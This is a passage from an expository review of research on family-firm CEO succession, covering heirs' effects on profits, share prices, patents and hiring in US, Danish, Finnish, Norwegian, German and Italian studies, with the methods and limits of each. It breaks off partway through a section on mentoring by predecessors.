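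He tested two more charitable explanations for the heirs' results. The first was that heirs' firms earn less because heirs keep implicit contracts, unwritten promises such as job security in return for lower pay, which last only while those in charge honor them. If so, professionals should have cut more jobs or sold more plants and equipment, but they did neither to any measurable extent. The second was that heirs sacrifice current profits for the long term, but they did not raise research spending significantly more than professionals did. These tests are fairly crude. The number of employees per dollar of assets doesn't measure pensions or wages, and a company can invest for the long term without spending on research.

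Villalonga and Amit found that only family firms with second-generation CEOs had lower valuations than nonfamily companies. Among the heirs in Pérez-González's sample, however, the change in operating returns was 2.2 points worse for the third and later generations than for the second. The first result concerns the level of market value, while the second concerns a change in profits and rests on about 40 successions. Even so, the two are hard to reconcile, and neither is a firm basis for predicting which generation will struggle.

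### Heirs and their colleges

The average for heirs combines sharply different results for those who had attended a selective college and those who had not. Pérez-González looked up where each new CEO had gone to college and used a 1980 guidebook to identify 189 selective institutions. The standard was not very high, since these colleges mainly considered applicants from the top half of their high school class. He reasoned that most heirs came from families that could afford any college, so an heir who had not attended one of the 189 was probably less able or less motivated.

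The 54 heirs with no record of attending a selective college account for the whole decline in operating returns. Three quarters of their companies became less profitable. These companies' operating returns and market-to-book ratios ended up about 25 percent lower, in relative terms, than those of companies that appointed professionals. Companies run by the 68 heirs who had attended a selective college showed no such gap.

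Among professionals, by contrast, those who had not attended a selective college did just as well as those who had. Only 34 percent had attended one, compared with 56 percent of heirs. The colleges' teaching is therefore unlikely to explain the difference among heirs. By the time a board considers a professional from an obscure college for CEO, he has spent decades proving himself to employers outside his family, so his degree adds little information. An heir may have faced no such test, and his college admission at 18 may be one of the few times a stranger judged him against other people.

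This evidence calls for caution, partly because heirs from less selective colleges tended to take over smaller companies that were unusually profitable for their industry, so their profitability had further to fall. Comparing them with similar companies reduces the average decline from 4.3 to 2.6 points, which is still large. Pérez-González also put eight heirs with foreign or unrecorded colleges in the less selective group, but the decline is just as clear among the other 46. The two groups of heirs were about the same age and had similar work experience when they took over, but college may reflect something else he could not observe, such as how demanding the parents were or how seriously the family took the choice of successor.

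At the weaker heirs' companies, the cost of goods sold rose by 3 percentage points as a share of sales, relative to companies under other heirs, and sales growth fell by about 7 points. This looks more like poor management than generosity to workers or patience with investments, although higher wages would also raise the cost of goods sold.

### Why the choice of successor still matters

Difference-in-differences controls for whatever is constant about a company, but not for a change that was already coming and that also influenced the choice of CEO. Amore, Bennedsen and colleagues (2025) write that appointing a family or nonfamily CEO is not a random decision, because boards try to find the right person for the job.

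Two habits of family firms could make heirs look worse than they are. According to Goergen and Mira, outgoing CEOs often want to leave the company in the best possible state, so family firms are less likely than others to change CEO after a bad spell. Families are also more likely to turn to an outsider when performance has been poor. Heirs would then tend to take over near a company's peak and outside professionals near its low point, so performance would fall under the heirs and recover under the outsiders even if both were equally good managers. Hsu, Yang and Lu (2025) made this criticism of before-and-after studies in *Post-Succession Performance of Family Firms and Its Determinants*, and added that an heir who expands the company may show a lower return on assets simply because the assets have grown.

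In Pérez-González's sample, past profitability did not predict whether an heir got the job, and he compared companies with others that had performed similarly. Over the three years before the handover, returns fell by 1.7 points at companies that chose an heir and by 0.9 points at those that chose a professional, a difference that could easily be chance. When he controlled for size, ownership and earlier performance together, the gap between heirs and professionals after the handover grew slightly, to 2.7 points. It is therefore unlikely, at least for these companies, that the gap arose simply because heirs took over at peaks and professionals at low points. But a board also knows things that are not in the accounts, such as that a patent is about to expire or that the largest customer is unhappy, and may choose the CEO accordingly.

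Hsu and colleagues matched each of 172 family successions at listed Taiwanese firms between 2000 and 2017 with a firm in the same industry, of similar size and valuation, that had no succession in the three years before or after. Shareholders in the succession firms earned an average of 36.5 percent over the next three years, compared with 45.4 percent in the matched firms. That gap of 8.9 percentage points is only marginally significant. The gap was 16.3 points, with stronger statistical evidence, when the heir had no master's degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Firms led by the 49 heirs with such a degree did not trail their matched firms.

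The split by education therefore appears in two countries, with different measures of both education and performance. But the matched firms in the Taiwanese comparison had no change of leader, so the gap combines the effect of choosing an heir with any disruption that succession itself may cause. *Passing the baton* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that shareholder returns are 5.7 percentage points lower in the five years after a succession than in the five years before, and that they decline whoever takes over.

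Eddleston and colleagues (2025), cited by Goergen and Mira, studied successions that follow the sudden death of a CEO who also owned the firm. A sudden death prevents the CEO from choosing when to leave, but the family still decides who comes next, so the choice between an heir and a professional can still depend on the firm's prospects. Isolating the effect of that choice requires something close to random assignment. The Danish researchers who found a way to approximate this estimated the loss from family succession at four percentage points or more.

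### Share prices on the day of the announcement

Investors have money at stake and may know some of what the board knows, so their reaction to a new CEO is also evidence. An event study measures that reaction. The researcher estimates how the share price normally moves with the market, using data from before the announcement (200 trading days in Pérez-González's case). Suppose a stock usually moves 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of the announcement and the stock rises 3.2 percent, the extra 2 percent is the abnormal return. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news.

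In Pérez-González's sample, the average abnormal return around the announcement was 1.7 percent for professionals and −0.2 percent for heirs, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the gain for professionals came from the 40 CEOs hired from outside the company, whose appointments raised the share price by 4.8 percent on average. The gain for professionals promoted from within was less than 1 percent and not significantly different from the result for heirs. A few large reactions also drove the overall averages. When Pérez-González used a test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme cases, he found no significant difference between professionals and heirs.

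A more basic problem is that the share price already reflects investors' expectations about who will take over. Imagine a company that would be worth $100 million under a professional and $90 million under the founder's daughter, and suppose investors think there is a 90 percent chance that she will get the job. The company will trade at $91 million. If the board names her, the price falls by only 1.1 percent, although choosing her costs shareholders 10 percent of the company's potential value. If the board names a professional, the price rises by 9.9 percent. A researcher who averaged such cases would find almost no reaction to heirs and a strong one to professionals, which is roughly what Pérez-González found. Every heir in his sample had been at the company for at least a year, so investors had often had time to anticipate the appointment.

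Investors can also learn something from the timing of an announcement. A founder who retires early may be ill or may know that next year's orders are weak, and a company can release good results on the same day. Pérez-González therefore treated the share-price results as secondary to those from the firms' accounts.

Sudden deaths come closer to being a surprise. He found 12 cases in which a CEO from the founding family, or one with a large stake, died unexpectedly in office. The share price rose in 10 of them, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of 6.6 percent. Investors may have thought a new CEO would do better, or that the company could now be taken over, but 12 cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

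Over a longer period, investors can learn what the new CEO is like, and share prices can adjust. An investor who bought shares in each company after a professional took over and held them for up to three years would have beaten comparable investments by 18 to 29 percent, depending on the benchmark. When an heir took over, the difference was not statistically significant. This agrees with the accounting results, but many things unrelated to the CEO can move a share price in three years.

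### When a relative replaces a hired CEO

The newest evidence seems to point the other way. Barroso and colleagues studied listed family firms that replaced a family CEO with a hired one, or a hired CEO with a family member. When a family member took over from a hired CEO, profitability improved over the next three years, but the firm's market value fell relative to its fundamentals. The researchers suggest that investors exaggerate the risk of an incompetent heir.

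Their account of the immediate share-price reaction has changed. In the abstract for a 2026 conference, they wrote that the market welcomes hired CEOs and penalizes returning family members. In their later ECGI post, they report about the same small average return in both cases, with no premium for hired CEOs and no discount for returning relatives. The result probably depends on details of the calculation, so neither version is strong evidence. Reactions to individual appointments can still be large. In 2025, shares of Kering, the French luxury group controlled by the Pinault family, rose 11 percent when it named Luca de Meo, the head of the carmaker Renault, as CEO.

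The later version does find one difference. Investors reacted better to a hired CEO when the family had a large share of the equity or votes. Barroso and colleagues take this as a sign that investors reward a powerful family for choosing to delegate. The example of the daughter suggests another possible explanation. Investors expect a relative more strongly when the family has more power, so a hired CEO surprises them more.

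The improvement in profits after a relative returns does not directly contradict Pérez-González, because the two studies mostly cover different transitions. In 98 of his 122 family successions, the new CEO was related to the outgoing one. The newer data include almost no such handovers, and the returning relative always follows a hired CEO. Profits under that relative are therefore compared with a hired CEO's record, not a founder's. Some families will have brought a relative back because the hired CEO was failing, in which case profits might have recovered under anyone, and others because a particularly capable daughter or nephew had become available. Neither situation resembles a founder handing over to a son who is next in line.

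Still, different transitions may not be the whole explanation. Pérez-González's sample includes 24 heirs who took over from a CEO outside the family, and his averages imply that their operating returns fell by about 0.6 points relative to similar companies, the same as for heirs who followed a relative. The group is small and covers US companies from an earlier period, but it shows no sign of the improvement that Barroso and colleagues found.

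The newer study found that when a hired CEO replaced a family member, return on assets did not improve, the firm's valuation fell, and its debt rose relative to its size. Nearly 60 percent of these CEOs came from inside the firm, and the family often kept the position of board chair. Many of them had therefore worked for the same family for years and now answered to a board that included the previous CEO. In Pérez-González's sample, share prices reacted most strongly to CEOs from outside the company, so a comparison of heirs with professionals may depend heavily on how many of the professionals were outsiders.

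## Natural experiments: firms whose successor was partly decided by chance

To find out what heirs do to firms, a researcher would ideally pick relatives or outsiders at random to succeed the retiring CEOs of several thousand companies, but no family would agree to that. Where families prefer to hand the firm to a son, however, a family succession is more likely if the CEO's first child is a boy, and the child's sex is roughly random. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, used the first child's sex to estimate how much a family succession changes a firm's profitability.

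They linked their 5,334 Danish successions to the national civil register, which records everyone's parents, spouses and children. Of the departing CEOs, 4,692 had at least one child. More than 80 percent of the first births took place before 1980, when few parents could learn a child's sex in advance, so whether the first child was a boy or a girl was almost certainly due to chance.

Economists call such a chance event an instrumental variable. It must change who takes over and must not affect the firm in any other way. The data can confirm the first condition directly. A relative took over in 39.0 percent of firms where the CEO's firstborn was a boy and in 29.4 percent where it was a girl. The CEO's own children account for the whole difference. They took over in 23.5 percent of firms when the firstborn was a boy and 12.7 percent when it was a girl, while spouses, siblings and other relatives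 took over about equally often in both groups.

### From two differences to one estimate

The next step is to compare how profits changed in the two groups, regardless of who took over. Between the three years before the succession and the three years after, operating return on assets relative to the industry average fell by 1.2 percentage points more where the firstborn was a boy. The difference was about 0.8 points after adjusting for the firm's size and earlier profitability.

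That sounds small, but the sex of the first child made no difference to the choice of CEO in most of these firms. Imagine 1,000 firms where the firstborn is a boy and 1,000 otherwise similar firms where it is a girl. A relative takes over in 390 of the boy firms and 294 of the girl firms. So in each group, about 294 firms would appoint a relative whatever the sex of the first child, and 610 would appoint someone unrelated. Only the remaining 96 are swayed by it. The other 904 have the same kind of successor in both groups, so they can't explain why profits differ. The whole 1.2-point difference in the average must come from the 96 firms, which make up 9.6 percent of the group:

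1.2 ÷ 0.096 = 12.5 percentage points

The division gives 12.6 with the unrounded data and 8.9 with the adjusted figures. Firms where chance swayed the choice of successor therefore seem to have earned operating returns 9 to 13 points lower under a family CEO than they would have under an unrelated one.

### Why the estimates differ so much

A simple comparison of firms that chose relatives with firms that did not shows a much smaller gap of 1.4 points. Compared with their industries, firms run by relatives stayed level and firms run by unrelated CEOs improved by 1.3 points. Bennedsen and colleagues also ran a version in which the chance event was the CEO's death in the year of the succession. The ranges in this table are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

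| Method | Loss under a relative (points) | Range | Firms described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.1 | All firms with a succession |
| Sex of firstborn, unadjusted | 12.6 | 4.2 to 21.0 | Firms where the firstborn's sex decided the choice |
| Sex of firstborn, adjusted | 8.9 | 1.3 to 16.4 | Firms where the firstborn's sex decided the choice |
| Death of the CEO | 3.7 | 1.0 to 6.5 | Firms where the CEO's death decided the choice |

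The paper's headline figure of "at least four percentage points" does not come from any single estimate. It is close to the estimate based on deaths and to the bottom of the range around 12.6, so it is best read as a conservative lower bound.

The gap between 1.4 and the larger figures may exist partly because families choose relatives when the firm's prospects are good and outsiders when there is trouble ahead. The simple comparison would then overstate how well heirs perform. An opposite bias could operate at the same time, because heirs who take over at a peak look worse than they are. If the Danish estimates are right, the bias in the heirs' favor is larger.

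The firms also differ. In industries where family successions are common, the estimated loss was 5.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many families in those industries would presumably appoint a relative whether the first child was a boy or a girl. Their firms count fully in the simple comparison but hardly at all in the estimates based on the firstborn's sex.

A third possibility is that an heir who gets the job because he is the firstborn son is weaker than the average heir. Bennedsen and colleagues tested this by comparing the new CEOs' backgrounds. Across all successions, relatives were 13 percentage points less likely than unrelated CEOs to have recently run another company and 17 points less likely to have attended college. Among the swayed firms, the gaps were nearly twice as large, at 24 and 31 points, but these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish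 from the overall ones. The researchers concluded that the swayed firms' heirs were not unusual, though the larger gaps mean they may still have been weaker.

Finally, some of the difference may be noise. Dividing by 0.096 multiplies any random error in the profit figures by about ten, and the range around the 8.9 estimate is so wide that it just includes 1.4. The large estimates are also hard to take literally, because a loss of 8.9 points would exceed the average Danish firm's operating return of 6.5 percent. The evidence that these successions reduced profits is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the reduction.

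The estimate based on deaths is more precise and has the advantage that a dying CEO rarely chooses when to leave. But a death can hurt a firm whoever takes over, for example because customers had dealt with the late CEO personally. Bennedsen and colleagues also combined the two methods by looking only at CEOs who had died and comparing those whose firstborn was a boy with those whose firstborn was a girl. This left 447 successions and gave an estimated loss of 14.8 points, with a margin of error of almost 28.

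### Where the losses were largest

Estimated losses were larger in industries where good management ought to matter most. They were 12.1 points in fast-growing industries, 13.3 where output tends to swing from year to year, 14.1 in industries with high wages and 15.7 in industries with well-educated workers. This pattern would fit a lack of managerial skill among heirs. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points or more, so the data can't establish that heirs do more damage in these industries than in others.

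Bennedsen and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the losses. The first was that heirs ran their firms as well as outsiders did but quietly moved some of the profits to the family. This would be easiest in a small firm without a board, but the loss was 11.4 points among firms of above-average size and 9.3 points among those with a formal board of directors. The second was that unrelated CEOs looked better because they arrived when a larger, more efficient company bought the firm. The data do not show who owned each firm, so the researchers looked at cases where a member of the departing CEO's family stayed on the board, and found a loss of 9.0 points.

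Within three years of the succession, firms run by relatives were an estimated 5.9 percentage points more likely than firms run by hired CEOs to be in bankruptcy or liquidation, though this could easily be chance. Among the less profitable half of firms, the difference was 17.2 points, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional standard. Another defense of heirs is that they accept lower profits to keep the firm alive, while a hired CEO might take risks that raise average profits but sometimes bankrupt the firm. The 17.2-point difference is weak evidence that heirs bankrupt firms, but it does count against this defense.

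### Could a firstborn son affect the firm in other ways?

All these estimates depend on the second condition, that the sex of the first child affects the firm only through the choice of CEO. No test can prove this, and small violations matter a lot because the division magnifies them too. If having a firstborn son reduced profitability by 0.1 points in some other way, the estimated loss under heirs would be about one point too large. An effect of 0.7 points would explain the gap between 8.9 and 1.4.

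Because the researchers studied changes in profitability, only an effect that grows or fades around the succession can distort the result.

*Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) uses records for Finland's whole population to show that parents whose first child is a girl go on to have slightly more children. The increase was 1.25 percent among people who had always been employees and 2.55 percent, or about six extra children per 100 parents, among people who were self-employed at 57. The increase among company CEOs was between these two. A larger family gives the founder more potential heirs to choose from, so firms whose founder had a girl first could perform better for reasons unrelated to the choice between heirs and outsiders.

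The Danish families show no such pattern. CEOs with a firstborn boy had 2.24 children on average and those with a firstborn girl had 2.23. Domnisoru and Miller cite earlier research that found a preference for sons in Finland but no significant one in Denmark, Norway or Sweden. Family size is therefore a stronger objection to using this method in Finland than to the original study.

A more serious concern is that founders may treat sons differently from daughters after they are born. In Finnish family firms run by fathers in male-dominated industries, about 42 percent of sons had worked alongside their father before the succession, and their sisters were 24 percentage points less likely to have done so. Daughters were also about 15 points less likely to own shares. A founder who has been training a successor for years may run the firm differently from one who expects to sell it. Kodama and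 colleagues (2021), cited by Domnisoru and Miller, found that having a potential successor led Japanese family firms to grow and to invest in information technology. If a founder with a son expands just before retiring, profits may dip afterwards for reasons largely unrelated to the son's ability.

Bennedsen and colleagues compared firms where the firstborn was a boy with firms where it was a girl. They found no significant differences in size, age or profitability at the time of succession, and the departing CEOs were equally likely to be divorced. The researchers repeated the calculation for a period before the succession, when a future heir could not yet have affected results as CEO, and found no significant effect. That result is reassuring but imprecise, with a margin of error of about eight points in either direction.

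The results for Finnish firms are similar. Four years before the succession, family-owned companies with a board and a CEO were about the same size whether the firstborn was a boy or a girl. The exception was very small businesses without a board, which had about 4 percent fewer employees if the owner's firstborn was a girl. Domnisoru and Miller suggest this is because a son who joins a tiny business is himself an extra employee.

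The sex of the first child could also affect which firms appear in the data. If founders with daughters more often sell or close the firm before naming a successor, boys will be overrepresented among the firstborn of departing CEOs. Boys make up 52.8 percent of them in the original Danish sample, compared with about 51 percent of all births, a difference at the edge of what chance would produce. In a larger Danish sample that covers more years, the share is 51.3 percent, which shows little sign of such selection.

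The worked example also assumed that no family does the reverse of what the method expects, appointing a relative if the first child is a girl and an outsider if it is a boy. This seems safe for most fathers, but it is less safe for mothers in industries that employ mostly women. Among small Finnish businesses run by such mothers, daughters were about 2 percentage points more likely than sons to carry on after the mother retired. Such families are a small minority in the Danish data, if only because men still held three quarters of top management jobs in Denmark in 2004.

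Even if the method is sound, it measures the effect of heirs who got the job because they were firstborn sons. Many of their families would have chosen an outsider if the same child had been a girl. Families that compare several children and pick the most capable, or appoint none if they all seem weak, may get much better results. Bennedsen and colleagues present their findings as evidence against primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits.

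### Children and other relatives in Finland

Domnisoru and Miller also studied nearly 19,000 Finnish companies that changed CEO between 2002 and 2016, and separated the departing CEO's children from other relatives. Children did about as well as professionals. Revenue grew at a similar rate under both, and assets grew slightly faster under children. Where the family owned at least half the shares, the typical change in operating return was 1.7 points better under a child than under a professional. Across all companies it was 0.9 points worse, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared each company with its industry.

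Companies that appointed siblings, spouses, parents or in-laws did much worse. Over the same period, their revenue fell about 18 percent and their employment about 11 percent relative to companies that appointed a professional.

This seems to contradict the Danish results, in which the losses come from firms that appointed a child. But the Finnish findings come from a simple comparison, which is subject to selection bias. When Domnisoru and Miller used the sex of the firstborn instead, the estimate for operating return was so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any effect, good or bad. A few companies with extreme returns probably account for much of the imprecision.

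For family-owned companies, the one clear result from the same method was that assets grew more under a child than they would have under a professional, by roughly two thirds on the central estimate. Such growth can lower return on assets even as profits rise. In Denmark, however, the estimated effect on assets was negative and not statistically significant, so expansion is unlikely to explain the losses there.

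The poor results of other relatives may have more to do with why the previous CEO left. When a son or daughter took over a family-owned company, the departing CEO was about 62 on average and had retired or died in roughly half of cases. When another relative took over, the departing CEO was about 45 and had retired or died in only one case in six. People who give up their own company at 45 may be ill, in debt or at odds with the rest of the family, and a brother or wife who steps in then has a harder job than a son who has had years to prepare.

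Research from Sweden also fails to confirm the losses found in Denmark. Bach (2016), cited by Domnisoru and Miller, found no harm from family CEOs in a simple comparison, and estimates based on the sex of the firstborn were again too imprecise to show whether there was any. The evidence that inheriting the top job reduces profits therefore comes largely from one country over nine years, though neither of the other two Nordic studies is precise enough to refute the Danish result.

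### More patents and fewer dismissals

*CEO Succession and Patenting in Family Firms* (Amore, Bennedsen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to patents instead of profit. It found that Danish firms obtained more patents under a relative than under a professional CEO, and that later patents cited those patents more often. Firms also dismissed fewer workers under relatives. The researchers suggest that the two results are connected, because employees who don't fear for their jobs are freer to try things that may fail.

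*CEO Succession and Innovation in Family Firms*, an earlier version of the study, covers 6,238 successions between 1990 and 2013. Having a firstborn son raised the chance of a family succession by about 11 percentage points, and family successions increased patenting by about 6 percent over the next five years.

The researchers added one to each firm's yearly patent count before calculating the 6 percent increase, because most small Danish firms never patent anything. For a firm that starts with no patents, the increase amounts to 0.06 patents a year, or about one extra patent every 16 years. This is tiny for a single firm but large compared with how little these firms patented before, and it probably reflects a few firms that started to patent regularly. When the researchers left out firms with no patents before the succession, the result was only marginally significant.

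An extra patent does not always mean a new invention. Patenting rose in the first year after the succession, which is early for a new CEO's research program to produce results. The researchers think some heirs were using patents to protect knowledge the firm already had. The increase was greatest under heirs with engineering degrees, but chance did not decide who studied engineering. A family with a technical business may be more likely to send a child to study it.

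Chen and colleagues (2021) argued that a firstborn son makes founders more innovative long before they retire. If so, comparing firms by the sex of the founder's first child would pick up differences between founders as well as between successors. The Danish researchers checked this in a sample about 20 times as large and found that, before the succession, firms whose founders had a firstborn son patented at almost the same rate as those whose founders had a firstborn daughter.

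### The people a firm can hire

An heir's appointment may also change who wants to work for the firm. Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon (2026), in *The Talent Gap in Family Firms*, measured this with scores from the cognitive test that the Danish military gives to 18-year-old men. The test has 70 questions and the average score is about 43, so its points are not IQ points. Detailed scores exist only for men who turned 18 in 2007 or later, so the study covers young male employees.

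In a simple comparison, the average score of new hires fell by about one point in the five years after a family succession, relative to firms that appointed an unrelated CEO. Using the sex of the firstborn and the number of sons as instruments, the researchers estimated a fall of 5 to 5.6 points among new hires and about 4 points among all employees. Only two of these four estimates are statistically significant. Both methods show a fall, but its estimated size again differs widely between them.

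In an experiment that didn't depend on owners' children, the researchers also asked economics and business students at the University of Copenhagen to rate 15 invented job advertisements. They told the students that an algorithm would use their ratings to match them with real jobs. Some advertisements said that a family owned the company, some said that a family owned and actively ran it, and others didn't mention a family. The researchers varied pay and benefits independently, so these could not explain the results. In a 2025 presentation of the study, Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon reported that top students were less likely to apply to companies that a family actively ran, by about 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Other students slightly preferred family-owned companies.

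Top students may have good reason to hesitate to join family firms. The researchers used employees' qualifications to predict which of five job levels each would have reached in a nonfamily firm. Members of the controlling family were about half a level above the prediction, and other employees were about half a level below it. Family firms also paid less than nonfamily firms for workers of the same ability.

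However, this explanation creates a problem for the method. The presentation also reports that able outsiders are much less likely to join a firm where a family member under 35 already works. If ambitious employees avoid a firm because the founder's son works there, he has affected the firm before becoming CEO, and the second condition fails. Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon considered this possibility and found that the sex of the firstborn did not predict employees' test scores before the succession. But the concern applies equally to the profit estimates, and it is a more plausible way for the condition to fail than family size.

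### What counts as performance

*The Ties That Bind*, by Lemos and Scur, examines how heirs manage day to day. It covers structured management practices, such as formal systems for monitoring work, at more than 900 firms in Europe and in emerging economies in Latin America. Lemos and Scur used the sex of the founder's children as the chance event. Having a son raised the likelihood of a family succession by about 30 percentage points, according to their 2019 discussion paper. That is three times the effect in Denmark, so their estimates describe a larger share of firms and magnify errors less. But parents can improve their chances of having a son by having more children, so the comparison is fair only between founders with families of similar size.

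They found that firms adopt fewer of these practices after a family succession. Heirs' lower average skill explains only part of the gap. In their summary for the development economics site VoxDev, *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management*, they point to family firms' implicit contracts with workers, which protect jobs. A CEO who can't dismiss employees without damaging the family's name has little use for a system that identifies the least productive ones.

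If that is right, some of what looks like bad management, in these practices or in operating return on assets, comes from heirs keeping a promise. The Danish finding of fewer dismissals under relatives fits this account. The finding on patents also fits, though less directly, because research costs money now and may pay off only after the three years over which the profit study measured returns.

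But kept promises and patient investment are unlikely to explain most of the Danish losses. Too few firms patent for research spending to affect the average much, and losses were largest in fast-growing industries with skilled workers, where firms have less reason to cut jobs. If the higher failure rate among weaker firms is real, it also limits how much workers gained, since a promise of secure employment does little for them if the firm is liquidated. Employees in a firm that survives may still be better off under an heir, even though its owners are poorer. A founder who wanted the firm to look after its workers could reasonably accept that result, but an outside shareholder would not.

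## Comparisons among heirs: selection, outside work and mentoring

A founder has to choose among particular relatives and decide how to prepare them, so an average for all heirs is of limited use. In the United States, heirs who had attended selective colleges did far better than those who had not. In Norway, heirs' performance differed most clearly by whether they were already working in the family firm years before taking it over.

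### Inside and outside heirs in Norway

Kustec and colleagues studied 2,372 family-controlled Norwegian firms that changed CEO between 2005 and 2010, following each for up to five years before and after the change. They compared these with 2,580 similar firms that changed CEO between 2011 and 2016. They matched firms that changed CEO in a given year only with firms that did so at least six years later, so no comparison firm had a new CEO during the years being compared. Most of the firms were small, with about ten employees on average.

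They define an inside heir as a member of the controlling family who worked full-time for the firm or sat on its board at least three years before becoming CEO. All other heirs count as outside heirs, including a few who had worked for the firm when they were younger. Of the 1,589 heirs who took over between 2005 and 2010, 74 percent were inside heirs.

More than half of the heirs were sons of the outgoing CEO. The average inside son took over at almost 38, after up to ten years in the firm, and the average outside son at 35. Kustec and colleagues estimate that at least 45 percent of inside sons had never held a full-time job anywhere else. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the employment records begin in 2000, when many of these men were already in their twenties or older, and so omit some early jobs.

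Relative to the comparison firms, operating return on assets rose by 1.3 percentage points under professional CEOs and by only 0.2 points under heirs. Inside heirs account for all of the 1.1-point gap. They trailed professionals by 1.7 points, so heirs as a group would have been about 1.3 points behind if outside heirs had only matched professionals. Outside heirs did slightly better than professionals, which narrowed the gap, although their lead could easily be due to chance.

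The table shows how operating return changed under different groups of heirs, in percentage points. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Group | Inside heirs | Outside heirs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heirs | −0.4 | +2.1 | 2.5 |
| Sons | −0.1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| Firstborn sons | −0.1 | +2.8 | 3.0 |
| Heirs who followed a CEO's death | −3.2 | +1.3 | 4.4 |

Inside heirs were slightly more likely to be sons, and a family that insists on a son has fewer candidates, so Kustec and colleagues compared sons only with other sons. If the smaller pool explained the inside heirs' results, the gap between them and other heirs should disappear in this comparison. It barely shrinks, and it is no smaller among firstborn sons. So the small pool of relatives doesn't explain why some heirs do better than others, though it may still lower heirs' performance in general.

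Comparing only heirs who took over after a CEO's death helps address the problem of timing. An heir with a good job elsewhere might agree to come home only when the firm is about to grow, and a CEO who expected that growth might time the handover to match. A CEO who dies can't time it this way. The gap between inside and outside heirs was larger after deaths, but only 89 inside heirs and 47 outside heirs took over after one. The difference is just significant for operating return and not significant for after-tax return on assets. Selection could still affect the comparison, because a relative can refuse to come back even after a death.

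Differences in earlier profitability may also explain the gap. About four years before the succession, operating return averaged 12.2 percent at firms that later appointed inside heirs and 10.2 percent at those that appointed outside heirs. Because returns tend to drift back toward the average, this difference would have favored the outside heirs. Kustec and colleagues compared changes within each firm but, unlike the main US study, did not match firms on earlier profitability. When they repeated the analysis with false succession dates three or four years too early, they found no significant gap, but returns at the outside heirs' firms fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. That decline may be chance, but if it was real, some of the later improvement was a recovery.

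### Learned habits or greater ability

Kustec and colleagues suggest that inside heirs fall behind because they have absorbed their parents' fixed ideas. If so, outside heirs should change the firm more, and they did. Under outside heirs, assets grew by about a fifth relative to the comparison firms, while under inside heirs they shrank slightly. Outside heirs also borrowed more, and more of the firm's managers and other employees left around the time they took over. These heirs had typically come from larger firms, which averaged 23 employees compared with fewer than eight at the family firm but were no more profitable.

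Among sons, more outside experience was also associated with better results. Operating returns were 0.65 points higher for each additional outside employer and 0.18 points higher for each additional year away from the family firm. When the researchers controlled for either measure, the gap between inside and outside sons was no longer statistically significant. But the gap only shrank from 2.2 points to between 1.4 and 1.7, so most of it remained unexplained. Better records of the heirs' early careers might account for more of it.

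The rival explanation is that the most able children get the best offers from other employers. Their firms would then do well because these heirs were already talented, and the years away would have added nothing. This would also explain why heirs with more outside employers did better, since able people tend to get more offers. Families may strengthen this selection if they call back a child working elsewhere only when that child seems promising, but by default promote one already at the firm.

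The heirs' backgrounds provide some support for this. About 33 percent of outside heirs had a bachelor's degree, compared with 26 percent of inside heirs, and 14 percent came from a job as CEO of another company, compared with 8 percent. The gap between inside and outside sons remained when Kustec and colleagues controlled for finishing high school or for having been a CEO. These are crude measures of ability, however, because more than 80 percent of both groups had finished high school and few had run a company.

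Kustec and colleagues argue that families should encourage their children to work elsewhere and use the results to choose among them, whether outside work builds ability or only reveals it. That is true for a founder with several children, but a founder with only one needs to know which explanation is right. If outside work builds ability, it will make the child a better CEO. If it only reveals ability, the child will come back no more able than before, and the founder will learn only whether to hire a professional.

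### Years inside the firm

*Is exposure to the family firm always good for the next CEO?* (Istipliler, Ahrens and colleagues, 2023) measures experience in the family firm in years, whereas the Norwegian study divides heirs into two groups. The researchers interviewed the new CEOs of 405 German family firms by telephone in 2010. The firms had between 30 and 1,000 employees, and the CEOs, who included heirs and people from outside the family, had taken over between 2002 and 2008. The researchers compared each firm's profit margin in the year of the succession with its margin in 2009, and adjusted for trends in its industry and among firms with similar earlier margins.

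Each additional year that the new CEO had spent in the firm beforehand was associated with a change in margin that was 0.065 percentage points worse, or about 0.65 points worse for ten years. This difference is modest, since the changes typically varied by about 4.5 points from firm to firm. The association was stronger in industries that spend heavily on research, where a CEO presumably has more need to abandon old methods.

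Among CEOs from outside the family, by contrast, results seemed to improve with experience in the firm for about the first 14 years and then worsen. Istipliler and colleagues suggest that these CEOs had to learn loyalty to the firm on the job, whereas heirs had learned it at home as children and so had less to gain from experience in the firm. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because neither the rise nor the fall is statistically significant on its own.

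The interviews also covered 24 kinds of change a new CEO might have made, such as replacing executives, dropping products, finding new suppliers or entering new markets. The average CEO had made almost nine. Each additional ten years a CEO had spent in the firm was associated with about one fewer change. This is the most direct evidence here that long exposure to a firm makes its next leader less likely to change it.

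Istipliler and colleagues emphasize that experience reduced the number of helpful changes by more than the number of harmful ones. But CEOs made nearly three times as many helpful changes as harmful ones, and both kinds fell by about 12 percent over ten years. Long-serving successors apparently made fewer changes of both kinds, with no sign that they were worse at telling good changes from bad ones. Some may also have had less to fix, if families keep a successor in the firm longer when it is running well. And 2009 was a year of deep recession in Germany, when reluctance to change may have done more harm than usual.

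### When the predecessor stays

Research on mentoring suggests that a parent who stays on to guide the new CEO does not make things worse, even if long exposure to the parent's way of running the firm is harmful. *Family CEO mentoring and post-CEO succession performance* (Quarato, Sanchez-Bueno and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,787 Italian family firms, each with revenue above 50 million euros and a single change of leader between 2003 and 2016.

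They had no direct record of mentoring, so they inferred it from who held which job. A firm counted as mentored if two family members at least 25 years apart in age had been joint CEOs for at least a year and the younger one then continued alone. They also included firms where the former CEO became chair while the younger relative ran the firm. Only 128 firms, or about 7 percent, qualified.

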